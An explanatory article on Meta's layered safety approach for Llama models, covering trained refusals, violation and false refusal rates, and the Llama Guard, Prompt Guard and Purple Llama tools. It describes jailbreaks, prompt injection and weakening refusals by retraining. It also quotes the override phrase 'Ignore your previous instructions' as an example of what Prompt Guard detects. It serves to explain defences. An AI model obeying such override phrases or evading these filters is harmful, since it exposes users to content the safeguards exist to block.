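# Meta's system-level approach to AI safety: Llama Guard, Purple Llama and the Llama chat models

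## Open-weight models, refusals and Meta's safety tools

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another. Meta announced the first of them in early 2023, and from Llama 2 onward anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download and run the released models. Since December 2023 Meta has also given away safety tools under the name Purple Llama. The best known, Llama Guard, is a language model that labels a user's message or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. Meta tells developers to treat the chat model as one component of a product and to put safety checks like Llama Guard around it.

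That advice splits the work of safety between Meta, which trains the model, and the person or company that runs it. The split might explain why Llama 3 and Llama 4 refuse fewer requests than Llama 2 did. If it does, someone who runs a newer model without the checks gets less protection than the system was designed to provide. Although Meta's newest models are called Muse, this still matters in practice because the developer site that carries Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* still lists Llama 3, Llama 4 and a section on the Llama safety tools.

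### Open weights and trained refusals

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Llama 2 came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta prefers the term "open source". However, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public material on Llama 4, reports that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, objects that restrictions in the Llama licences rule it out.

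*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on that generation, describes how developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions, match human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives, and may well follow a question with more questions. After post-training, it is an instruct model and can hold a conversation and carry out requests. Meta publishes both pre-trained and instruct models. In the second generation, the instruct version was called Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced it, cautioned that Meta had tested only in English and could not cover every scenario, so developers should do their own safety testing and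 tuning before deploying it.

Models learn to refuse requests during post-training, typically with a sentence or two of explanation. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a handbook for developers that the company issued with Llama 2, describes the main techniques. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts that people have paired with good replies, some chosen for helpfulness and some for safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several replies to the same prompt under a written policy. A separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies that score well. If the policy ranks a polite refusal above a set of burglary instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

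The third technique, context distillation, trains the model on its own output. The trainer puts a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, collects the more careful reply, and trains the model on it so that the model learns to associate the hostile prompt with a safe answer. Developers then look for weaknesses in this training through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. Meta had employees, contract workers and outside vendors test Llama 2 on subjects from human trafficking to unqualified medical advice, using hypothetical questions, misspelt inputs and long dialogues.

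These steps shift the probabilities of the model's responses rather than adding rules that forbid topics. The model generalizes from its training examples to new prompts, so it can miss a harmful request in unfamiliar wording or refuse a harmless one that resembles the requests it learned to decline.

Further training can shift the same probabilities again, so Meta loses control of a model's refusals once somebody has downloaded it. A company that runs a model on its own machines can monitor requests, add a filter or close an abuser's account. Meta can do none of this to a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. The person who has the copy may retrain it on new examples, as Meta encourages developers to do for ordinary product reasons, and may weaken its refusals, intentionally or not. They may also start from the pretrained version, which has had no safety fine-tuning. Old copies keep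 working even if Meta publishes a safer version.

Meta's remaining means of control are mostly legal. The licence prohibits certain harmful uses, and Meta gave an address in the handbook for reporting violations, but someone has to notice a violation first. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta also recognises anyone who modifies the model as the owner of their modifications.

### Violation rate and false refusal rate

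Testers need two numbers because a model can err in two directions. The violation rate, or VR, is the share of test prompts to which a model gives an answer that breaks the safety policy. Suppose the policy forbids help with scams and a test prompt asks for a letter that talks pensioners into a fraudulent investment. A model that writes the letter violates the policy. If its answers violate the policy on 10 of 200 prompts, its VR is 5%. The model can also avoid a violation without refusing, for instance by explaining how such letters work on their victims and how to spot them, so VR is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate.

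The false refusal rate, or FRR, is the share of harmless test prompts that the model declines to answer. The April 2024 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* gives the example of a user asking how to protect yourself from identity theft. This is a borderline prompt, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, because it shares its vocabulary with requests from thieves. A model that declines 30 out of 200 such prompts has an FRR of 15%.

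A model's violation rate (VR) means little without its false refusal rate (FRR). A program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would have a perfect VR of zero, but its FRR would be 100% and it would be useless. If a model with a VR of *v* that never refused harmless requests is made to refuse a random fraction *p* of all requests, its VR falls to (1 − *p*) × *v* and its FRR rises from zero to *p*. Refusing half of all requests at random would therefore halve the VR without teaching the model anything about harm. A model has learned something about harm only if its VR falls by more than the rise in its FRR can explain, and readers need both figures to check this.

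Meta described the choice in the handbook as a dial, where stopping more unwanted content also stops more acceptable content. The company thought that avoiding this trade-off was "probably impossible", though it expected overall safety to keep improving as models advance. Both can be true because the trade-off is between caution and helpfulness in a model of given skill. A model that is better at telling the identity thief from the worried customer can improve in both.

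Both rates also depend on which prompts the tester considers harmful. Meta's other example in the same passage is the question "How does a ponzi scheme operate?", put to a model whose policy forbids assistance with scams. A full explanation is the most helpful reply but, on a strict reading of the policy, the least compliant one. One tester could classify the question as harmful and count the explanation as a violation, while another could classify it as harmless and count a refusal to answer as a false refusal. Rates from two laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories used comparable prompts and policies.

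### What Meta advised in 2023

In its July 2023 handbook, Meta warned that safeguards tuned into a model "will not have perfect performance and may be subverted". It recommended further safeguards at the two points where a deployer can intervene, before the user's text reaches the model and before the model's text reaches the user.

For inputs, the handbook covers prompt filters, which block certain messages or return a fixed reply, and prompt engineering, in which the system adds context or constraints to what the user wrote. For outputs, it compares blocklists with classifiers. A blocklist of forbidden phrases is easy to set up but crude, since a word that is suggestive in one setting may be medical in another. A classifier, a model trained to classify passages by their meaning, takes more work but can recognise harmful content in unfamiliar wording. Filters also restrict what users can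 do, and Meta advises developers to weigh this against the gain in safety. It also advises them to check their filters in every language their customers use, because Llama's training data was mostly English.

The advice usually appears in a shorter and stricter form. In the July text, filtering "may be appropriate" for some inputs, and developers "can apply" several methods to outputs. When Meta summarised the handbook five months later, in December 2023, it said it recommended "that all inputs and outputs to the LLM be checked and filtered" under guidelines suited to the application. The wording for Llama 4 is firmer still. The model description in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, lists Llama Guard and its companions as protections that developers "should deploy".

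In July 2023, Meta had no guard model for Llama to hand out. The handbook refers developers to Microsoft's content filters on its Azure cloud, a public list of offensive words and a sensitive-topics classifier from earlier chatbot research. *Responsible Use*, an assessment by the Washington think tank New America, suggested that the handbook could be more technical and could work through hypothetical cases. Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) reported a more basic complaint from critics, that a guide was not enough to manage misuse of an open model after its release. They had a point, since a handbook works only on deployers who want to follow it. A free filter has the same limit, though it saves willing deployers the work of building one.

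### The Purple Llama launch

Meta announced Purple Llama on 7 December 2023. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) presents it as an umbrella project for safety tools and tests, under licences that permit both research and commercial use. Meta released Llama Guard and CyberSecEval the same day. Llama Guard is the classifier for inputs and outputs, which Meta made by further training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. CyberSecEval is a set of tests that measure how often a language model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with a cyberattack. Llama Guard protects a running product, whereas CyberSecEval only gives developers test results that someone still has to act on. In Meta's first results, the tested models recommended insecure code and complied with malicious requests often enough for the company to call the risks "meaningful".

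The "purple" in Purple Llama comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to expose its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. Purple teaming combines the two, using what the attackers find to improve the defence. Meta argued that generative AI needs both, and the first two tools fit the idea fairly well, since CyberSecEval tests models for weaknesses and Llama Guard helps protect against harmful content.

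Meta's long list of partners included the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia; the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft; IBM; Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models; and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It also included the AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta was helping to lead and had announced only three days earlier. The commitments were mostly about future work. Meta "look[ed] forward to partnering" with these organisations, and the list does not show what each later contributed.

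The day after Meta announced Purple Llama, Willison (2023) objected in *Announcing Purple Llama*, a short post on his software blog, that Meta offered almost nothing against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. He suspected that Meta's researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix the problem. Seven months later, Meta released Prompt Guard, a tool aimed at that attack.

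### Models and tools, release by release

The Llama 2 licence gives the release date as 18 July 2023 (Meta, 2023), so the model had been available for 142 days before Llama Guard appeared. Until then, any safety that Meta itself supplied had to come from the model's weights.

Meta (2024) released Llama 3 on the same day as Code Shield, a filter for insecure code, and a second version of Llama Guard, making it the first Llama generation to launch with its filters. Meta also reported "substantially reduced false refusal rates", which it attributed to better post-training. It did not mention the filters as a cause, although the timing suggests a possible link.

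Meta generally released later safety tools alongside the model capabilities they covered. It extended Llama Guard to eight languages with Llama 3.1, according to Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) introduced a guard model that accepts images and another that engineers had cut from 2,858 to 438 megabytes, small enough for phones. The update for Llama 4 came slightly later than the model. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) listed the company's existing tools, and Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced the update 24 days later. Meta also released Llama 3.3 between Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, and used it as the comparison for Llama 4's refusals on political topics.

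| Model | Release date | Safety tools released beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Responsible Use Guide only; Llama Guard and CyberSecEval followed on 7 December 2023 |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Llama Guard 2, Code Shield, CyberSecEval 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard, CyberSecEval 3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, Llama Guard 3 1B |
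| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | No new guard model; Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2, LlamaFirewall and CyberSecEval 4 followed on 29 April 2025 |

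## Safety in the model and safety in the system around it

Model-level safety is safe behaviour trained into a model's weights, including its refusals. System-level safety means the safeguards that a deployer, the person or company running the model, places around it, such as filters on prompts and answers. Meta makes much the same distinction in the July 2024 edition of its handbook. It counts preparing training data and using human feedback as model-level work, and describes the system level as the place for "the most context-specific safety mitigations".

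Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, whereas a filter is separate software. The deployer can adjust, replace or omit the filter without changing the model, and someone who downloads only the model does not get it. Meta and deployers can each work on both the model and the system around it. For example, a hospital that retrains Llama on its own examples changes the model itself, and Meta adds safeguards around the model in its own products.

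System prompts fall between safety in the model and safety in the system around it. A system prompt is text that the deployer puts before the conversation, such as "You are a homework helper for nine-year-olds," and the model reads it along with the user's messages. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it works only as well as the model has been trained to follow such instructions, and no second program checks the model's output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* defines a direct jailbreak as an attempt to override a model's safety training or its system prompt, so one attack can defeat both.

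Usage policies and account bans apply to people rather than text. The handbook groups prompt engineering and penalties for repeat offenders with filters under "system-level alignment". This is reasonable because all three lie outside the model's weights, but they fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | What it is | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A tendency in the model's weights | Unfamiliar wording gets past it, or someone retrains the model |
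| Input or output filter | A separate program that checks each prompt or answer | It mislabels the text, or the deployer never installs it |
| System prompt | Instructions that the model reads before the conversation | The user's messages override it |
| Usage policy | Written rules for users | Nobody notices the violation |
| Account ban | Loss of access after a violation | The user opens another account or runs a private copy |

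### Meta also trains Llama to refuse

Meta still builds safety into the model as well as recommending filters. It tuned Llama 3 to lower both its violation rate and its false refusal rate, and the Llama 3 paper says that the filters supplement "model-level mitigations by providing more flexibility and control". Meta's researchers also tested the largest Llama 3 model without any filter. It broke the safety policy significantly less often than a rival open model, though it refused more harmless prompts. Nobody outside Meta can reproduce that comparison, because the test prompts are internal and the paper does not name the rival, but it shows that the model refused some prompts without a filter.

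The same is true of Llama 4. Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, the model card (the document a developer publishes to describe a model) for the smaller of the first two Llama 4 models, states that the main purpose of safety training is to offer developers a model that is safe from the start, "reducing the workload needed to deploy safe AI systems". This suggests that Meta does not intend developers to rely on filters alone for safety.

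Meta advises against running the model alone. The Llama 3 paper describes developers' practice, observing that in various real applications "models are not used in isolation but are integrated into broader systems". The Llama 4 card makes a claim about design, saying that large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and need additional guardrails "as required". Meta's *Developer use guide resources*, a companion page to the Developer Use Guide that succeeded its earlier handbook, likewise says that developers should deploy "appropriate system level safeguards". A deployer could read "as required" as permission to skip a filter, but Meta's *Llama Protections*, the web page for the safety tools, repeats the 2023 advice to filter all inputs and outputs.

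### The case for a less restrictive model

Meta's reasons for this arrangement are scattered across its documents. Put together, they make an argument with five steps:

1. The right limit on a model's answers depends on the application.
2. The company that develops the model cannot know the application.
3. A deployer can set a separate filter for each application more cheaply than anyone can retrain the weights.
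4. So the model should refuse less by default, and the filter should carry the application's limits.
5. Deployers will fit the filter.

The fourth step is meant to follow from the first three. The fifth is an assumption about behaviour. Without it, the argument supports a way of dividing the work but does not show that users will be safe.

Meta states the first premise outright. In the handbook, it tells developers to base their content policy on the product and its audience, including users' ages, and on the companion page it adds that laws and standards differ by sector and region. The second premise is close to Meta's own words in the Llama 4 card, which describes Llama as a foundational technology for many uses and leaves developers to define their own policies.

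Meta states only half of the third point, that filters are more flexible. According to the Llama 3 paper, a deployer can switch Llama Guard 3 on for some kinds of harm and off for others. The cost comparison is a plausible inference. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters in total, whereas the current guard model has 12 billion and, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, runs on a single graphics processor.

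The fourth premise needs more care because "refuse less" can mean two things. A model can refuse fewer harmless requests because it has become better at recognising them, which needs no filter to make it safe. It can also answer more requests that would be unacceptable in some applications, and those applications then need something else to block the answers. Meta says in the Llama 4 card that it put "great emphasis on driving down model refusals to benign prompts", which is the first meaning. It comes near the second when it says that it aligns the model for "a standard set of risks" and that developers are "in the driver seat" to tailor safety beyond that. It does not say that the model can refuse less because a filter will catch what gets through, so that link is a reconstruction. The card gives a different reason for making the model less judgmental, which is freedom of expression and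 respect for users' autonomy, and that reason would hold even if Llama Guard did not exist.

The fifth premise is entirely reconstructed, since Meta writes that developers should add safeguards but doesn't say that they will. Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E* notes that its managed version of the model does not use Llama Guard, unlike its managed versions of earlier Llama models.

To see the reasoning behind the fourth premise, let *M* be the set of requests that the model will answer, and *F* the set of requests whose answers one application's filter lets through. Users of that application get answers only to requests in both sets, *M* ∩ *F*. A stricter filter makes this set smaller, but no filter can make it larger than *M*. If one set of weights has to serve both a drug reference for nurses and a site for adult fiction, *M* must include requests for drug doses and for erotica, and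 each deployer's filter then has to narrow that set. More generally, *M* must contain every request that any legitimate application needs answered.

If a deployer leaves the filter out, users get the whole of *M*, which was sized for all applications together and is likely to be too broad for any one of them.

### Objections to the first four premises

Some content is wrong in every application. No legitimate product needs sexual material about children or instructions for making nerve gas, so the first premise is false if it covers all content. Such content lies outside *M* anyway, and Meta can train the model to refuse it without taking anything from honest deployers. Meta seems to accept this, since the Llama 4 card singles out child safety, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons for additional work. The case for moving limits into a filter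 therefore still holds, but only for content that is acceptable in some applications and not in others, such as medical advice or erotica.

The second premise can also support the opposite conclusion. Not knowing who will use the model could be a reason for Meta to choose a strict default. A deployer will also hear from annoyed users within days if the model refuses too much, but may not notice that it refuses too little until somebody is harmed. The usual reply is that a filter cannot undo a strict default. The deployer would have to retrain the model, which costs money and may weaken refusals that should have stayed.

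System prompts weaken this reply because they can make a model more permissive as well as stricter. The Llama 4 card includes a sample system prompt for developers that tells the model not to refuse prompts about political and social issues, and Meta reports that system prompts can reduce false refusals. Meta could therefore train a stricter model that becomes more permissive when the system prompt describes a suitable application. If the model ignored such a prompt, it would refuse needlessly, whereas leaving out a filter lets through an answer that should not have reached the user.

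This alternative has its own weakness with open weights, because anyone who runs a private copy can write a system prompt that claims to be from a hospital. It makes more sense on a hosted service, where the deployer writes the system prompt and users cannot edit it. The fourth premise therefore also depends on the claim that system prompts are too unreliable to enforce an application's limits. That may be true, given how jailbreaks work, but the first three premises do not establish it.

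The third premise is that the filter adds protection the model lacks. But Llama Guard and the Llama chat models are closely related and may miss the same things. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by further training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It reused data from the chat model's safety training, and used Llama 3 to label generated answers and help clean the training set. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down the pretrained Llama 4 Scout and training what remained to classify content, with no additional pre-training. According to its model card, gaps in the training data may limit the guard's common-sense judgment, multilingual ability and coverage of the policy. If neither model learned a slang term for a drug in pre-training, the chat model may answer a question that uses it and the guard may let the answer through.

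Because of such shared blind spots, a general test of an output filter can underestimate how often the whole system breaks the policy. If the model alone breaks the policy on a share *v* of test prompts, and the filter misses a share *m* of those bad answers, the system's violation rate is *v* × *m*. Suppose that *v* is 10% and that the filter misses 30% of harmful text in a general test, which gives an estimated system rate of 3%. The answers that this particular model gets wrong may not resemble the text in that test. If the filter misses 60% of them, the system's rate is 6%.

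The chat model and the guard cannot share all their blind spots, because in Meta's tests Llama Guard 3 removed almost two-thirds of violations on average. A guard also has an easier task in one respect, since it can read the finished answer. A prompt in coded language may look innocent while the reply plainly gives harmful instructions. Deployers who worry about the blind spots that remain can add a guard from another developer. Meta says that there is "no one-size-fits-all guardrail" and encourages deployers to combine its tools with others. That is sound advice, but each additional filter costs money to run and may block more harmless requests.

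Deployers also face extra work when the ready-made categories do not fit their needs. Switching a category off is easy, but changing which content within a category is allowed may require retraining. Meta provides worked examples for tuning Llama Guard on a deployer's own data. Although the model is much smaller, retraining it still requires labelled examples and someone who can check the outcome.

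The last objection is that a guard can only stop text, whereas a chat model can answer a risky question carefully. Llama Guard only labels text. If someone asks how many sleeping pills are dangerous, a good reply might give general safety information, ask whether the person is all right and mention a helpline. An input filter that blocks the question prevents that reply.

Meta's answer is to filter the output. According to the Llama Guard 4 card, this gives the model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe prompt, and the system censors the response only if it is unsafe. The card also reports that in some internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did but also increased refusals more. A deployer could also use the guard's label in other ways, for instance to send flagged questions back to the model with a more cautious system prompt.

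Both remedies rely on a chat model that can handle a dangerous subject well, and only training can provide that. The chat model may also judge requests better than the guard does. Meta found that larger Llama 3 models were better than the 8-billion-parameter version at telling hostile requests from borderline ones. That finding concerns chat models, not guards, but Llama Guard 3 is the size of the smaller model and may protect one with 405 billion parameters. The fourth premise is therefore defensible only if making a model refuse less does not mean giving it less safety training.

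### Three applications under both designs

The two designs give different results in practice. In the strict design, Meta trains the model to be cautious and the deployer adds no filter. In the filtered design, the model refuses fewer requests and each deployer sets Llama Guard to suit the product. The three cases below are hypothetical, but the category definitions come from the Llama Guard 4 card.

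A nurse using a hospital's reference tool asks what dose of paracetamol is toxic for a 50-kilogram patient. Under the strict design, the model may decline or advise her to see a doctor, because someone planning an overdose could ask the same question. The hospital can explain the setting in a system prompt, but if that fails, it has to retrain the model.

Under the filtered design, the model answers, but the hospital must first switch off Llama Guard's Specialized Advice category. This category covers responses that contain "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", and the tool is meant to give medical advice. Switching it off also removes a check the hospital might want to keep, on responses that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. The category for suicide and self-harm can stay on, although it may sometimes flag an answer about a toxic dose, since the question alone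 does not show that the user is a nurse. The filtered design is still better here because the hospital controls who can log in and can accept franker answers. Neither design deals with the worst error such a tool could make, a wrong dose. Llama Guard checks whether a response contains medical advice, not whether the advice is correct.

A site for adult fiction is the clearest case for a separate filter, because the deployer can remove one limit and keep a related one. Under the strict design, the model refuses to write erotica, so the site has to retrain it or find a version that somebody else has retrained. Retraining may also remove other refusals, including those that protect children. Under the filtered design, the site switches off the Sexual Content category, which covers "responses that contain erotica", and leaves Child Sexual Exploitation on. That category includes responses that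 merely describe the sexual abuse of children, so calling a passage fiction does not exempt it.

It works only if the model itself will produce erotica, and the training data can be an obstacle as well as refusals. When Meta collected web text for Llama 3, it removed sites known to contain adult content. A model trained on few examples of a genre may write it badly even when it doesn't refuse, and changing the filter settings can't fix that.

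For a children's tutor, the strict design is safer when the subject is erotica or drug recipes, but limits set for the general public do not suit nine-year-olds. A model that declines to help with violence may still describe a medieval execution in graphic detail to a child who asks about history. Llama Guard's standard categories would not reliably stop this, because the category for violent crimes covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse violence, and a vivid description need not do any of these. The tutoring company therefore has to write its own policy and tune a guard to it, while a system prompt sets the vocabulary and tone.

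A child might also tell the tutor that a friend has been cutting herself. Blocking that message would be a serious failure, because the tutor should respond kindly and urge the child to tell an adult they trust. The company therefore needs a well-trained model and should filter the model's output rather than the child's message. The filtered design requires more work from the tutoring company than from the other two deployers, but the company also takes the greatest risk if it leaves out the filter, because its pupils would then be using a model with limits loose enough for the nurses and the novelists.

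## How Llama Guard and the other tools work

A tutoring company can write its own rules for Llama Guard because the policy is part of the model's input on every check. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) reviewed three earlier moderation services: the Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. They objected that each service enforced a fixed policy and that customers could send it text but could not retrain it. None treated judging a user's question and judging a chatbot's answer as different tasks. The researchers instead trained a general language model to apply whatever policy it receives.

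### The input and the verdict

For each check, the deployer's software assembles a single block of text in four parts as Llama Guard's input. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot advises stealing one from the zoo.

| Part of the input | What it contains | In the tiger example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Numbered harm categories, with descriptions of what is and is not acceptable in each | A list that includes Criminal Planning as category O3 |
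| Task type | An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's | One check for the user, another for the chatbot |
| Conversation | One exchange or several | The question about buying a tiger and the advice to steal one |
| Output format | Instructions for the verdict | "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, and category codes on a second line if the verdict is "unsafe" |

Llama Guard labels the question "safe", since asking how to buy a tiger breaks none of the rules. It labels the answer "unsafe" and adds the code O3, because the answer encourages theft.

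The same model labels both user inputs and chatbot outputs, with only the wording of the task changed. Inan and colleagues separated the tasks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. A single check of the whole conversation would show that something was unsafe but not who had said it, so a product might penalise a user for an innocent question. With separate labels, the product can withhold an unsafe answer without penalising the user. However, a deployer who filters both inputs and outputs has to run the guard twice for every exchange.

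Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama Guard 4, specifies that the conversation part must leave out the chatbot's answer when the guard checks the user's message. When the guard checks the answer, the user's message must be included too, because a reply such as "yes, about twenty" means little without the question. The template also limits the verdict to the last message. Earlier messages serve as context, so one old violation should not make the guard flag everything that follows.

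The verdict also comes with a score. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. In Llama 2's vocabulary, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the verdict is complete after one step. The score, *p*, is the probability of "unsafe" at that step. The deployer chooses a threshold, *t*, and treats the message as unsafe if *p* is at least *t*.

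A message that scores 0.35 passes if the threshold is 0.5, the value Meta used when it tested Llama Guard 2, but not if the threshold is 0.3. Lowering the threshold can increase recall, the share of unsafe items that the guard catches. It can also increase the false positive rate, the share of safe items that the guard flags. A deployer can therefore make Llama Guard stricter or more lenient without changing the policy or the weights.

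The category codes let the deployer's software respond differently to different harms, for instance by showing a helpline number when the code is for self-harm. However, *p* covers the policy as a whole, so the individual codes have no scores. To score one category, Inan and colleagues ran the check again with only that category in the policy. A deployer who wanted a separate threshold for each of 14 categories would need 14 runs per message.

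### Training the model to read the policy

Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, mainly because it would be easier and cheaper for others to run. The model needed further training, because when the researchers asked the original version to classify messages from a public test set, it produced malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

To train Llama Guard, Meta's researchers started with conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They kept only the first user message from each and had one of Meta's internal Llama models write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned both to a category. Of the resulting 13,997 prompts with their answers, the researchers used three-quarters for training and the rest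 for evaluation.

The red team judged 6,769 prompts and 7,447 answers unsafe, so at least 678 of the unsafe answers followed a safe prompt, as in the tiger example. Criminal Planning had 3,915 prompts, but Suicide and Self-Harm had only 89, and a random three-quarters of those would be about 67. For rare categories like this one, the guard has to rely heavily on what Llama 2 learned in pre-training.

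Meta trained Llama Guard for 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A deployer with labelled examples could repeat a run of that size, which supports Meta's case that limits are easier to adjust in a filter than in a large chat model.

If every training example had listed the same six categories in the same order, the model could have memorised that advice about theft is O3 and ignored the policy. The researchers varied the examples to prevent this:

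- They removed a random number of categories that the message did not violate. The advice to steal a tiger stays "unsafe" when Sexual Content disappears from the list.
- They removed every category that the message did violate and changed its label to "safe". Without Criminal Planning in the policy, the advice to steal a tiger counts as safe.
- They shuffled the category numbers. If Criminal Planning comes first, the correct code for the same advice is O1.

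Labelling advice to steal a tiger as "safe" when the relevant category is left out of the policy trains the model to classify a message only by the categories it receives. The operator of an adult fiction site relies on this when removing Sexual Content from the policy so that the guard will allow erotica.

These changes did not alter the category descriptions, so a model could still do well in training by relying on a category's name, such as "Criminal Planning", and making little use of its description.

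Llama Guard is still a language model that will continue any text, and it has had no safety training for conversation, so using it as a chatbot may produce offensive or dangerous replies. Outside contractors who tested it for such replies found no risks beyond those of the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which was already available to download.

### Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4

Meta built each later version on a newer Llama model and extended what the guard could check.

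| Version | Release | Base model | Categories | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 | Text, mainly English |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Text in eight languages, including search and code tool use |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Text, on small devices |
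| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B | 13 | English text with one image |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut to 12B | 14 | Text in eight languages, and text with one or more images |

Meta trained Llama Guard 2 to use the descriptions as well as the names. Its engineers took existing training examples and had Llama 2 70B write a different policy for each that would reverse the correct label. Suppose an answer explains how to pick a lock, and the original policy forbids it as help with burglary. A rewritten policy might allow lock-picking as a hobby, which would make the same answer safe. Because the message is identical in both examples, the model can label both correctly only by using the policy text.

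Llama Guard 2 also adopted categories from MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, but left out elections and defamation. Meta explained that judging those categories requires current facts and a way to check whether a statement is true, and it advised developers to add a system that looks information up. Three months later, Meta included both categories in Llama Guard 3, though that version's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, warns that the guard may still need up-to-date knowledge to judge them.

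Llama Guard 3 8B was also the first version that Meta trained for tool use, in which a chat model queries a search engine or runs code it has written. To create training examples for search, Meta had Llama 3 answer questions using real web search results. For code, it used one language model to write safe and unsafe requests and another to write the programs. The second model had no safety training, because a model with such training would have refused many of the unsafe requests, leaving too few bad examples for the guard to learn from.

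To reduce false alarms, Meta added harmless prompts in several languages that chat models are likely to reject. It also published a compressed version that is about 40% smaller. According to the Llama 3 paper, prompts were harder to label than responses, and human labels were slightly better than the model's, especially on borderline prompts.

The guard for phones is a compressed version of *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, which Meta fine-tuned from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) reported in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* that it classified content about as well as the uncompressed guard or better. The compressed guard produces its first token within 2.5 seconds on an ordinary Android phone's processor. That token is the verdict, so a user might wait that long for the guard to check a prompt before the chat model starts to answer.

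Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* describes a guard that reads one image together with the accompanying text. Meta's engineers collected prompts with matching images, used in-house Llama models to write good and bad answers, and had people or Llama 3.1 405B label them. They also trained the guard to flag answers that identify a real person from a photograph.

A prompt that contains an image can be very ambiguous. Meta gives the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the question is safe depends on which object the user means, and the guard cannot determine this until the chat model has answered. In Meta's tests, the Vision guard caught 62% of unsafe prompts but 92% of unsafe responses, so the company recommends using it to check responses in such cases.

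Meta made Llama Guard 4 by removing most of an existing model, Llama 4 Scout. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token passes through the same weights. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain alternative blocks of weights called experts. Each of these layers in Scout has sixteen routed experts, a router that selects which of them processes a given token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

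Meta deleted the routed experts and the routers and kept the shared expert as an ordinary dense layer. The resulting model has 12 billion of the original 109 billion parameters and lacks anything that only the routed experts had learned in pre-training.

Meta then trained Llama Guard 4 for safety classification. The engineers combined the data for Llama Guard 3 8B and the Vision guard, then added examples in other languages and examples with several images, mostly two to five. About three-quarters of the mix was text only. Llama Guard 4 can replace both older guards, although Meta still sees a use for the 1B version on small devices. It classifies an image only together with text, and Meta does not support using it on AI-generated images, which is a problem for products whose users upload them.

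### Prompt Guard

Llama Guard classifies messages by whether their content is harmful. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to take control of a chat model, such as "Ignore your previous instructions", even when the text describes no harm. A plain question about how to make a bomb is outside Prompt Guard's scope because it does not try to override the model's instructions, but Llama Guard 4 flags it under Indiscriminate Weapons.

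Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3 8B, and it produces scores rather than text. Meta fine-tuned it from mDeBERTa, a small multilingual model from Microsoft. The first version had separate labels for direct jailbreaks and indirect injections (hidden instructions). The Llama 3 paper gives Prompt Guard's detection rates on five sets of attacks.

| Test set | Attacks detected | Harmless inputs wrongly flagged |
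|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks similar to the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections similar to the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| English jailbreaks from other sources | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Machine-translated jailbreaks | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Indirect injections from CyberSecEval | 71.4% | 1.0% |

The near-perfect rates are for attacks that resemble the training examples, so the other rows are a better guide to how the tool performs in practice. Prompt Guard missed more than a quarter of the indirect injections, the kind of attack that had worried Willison.

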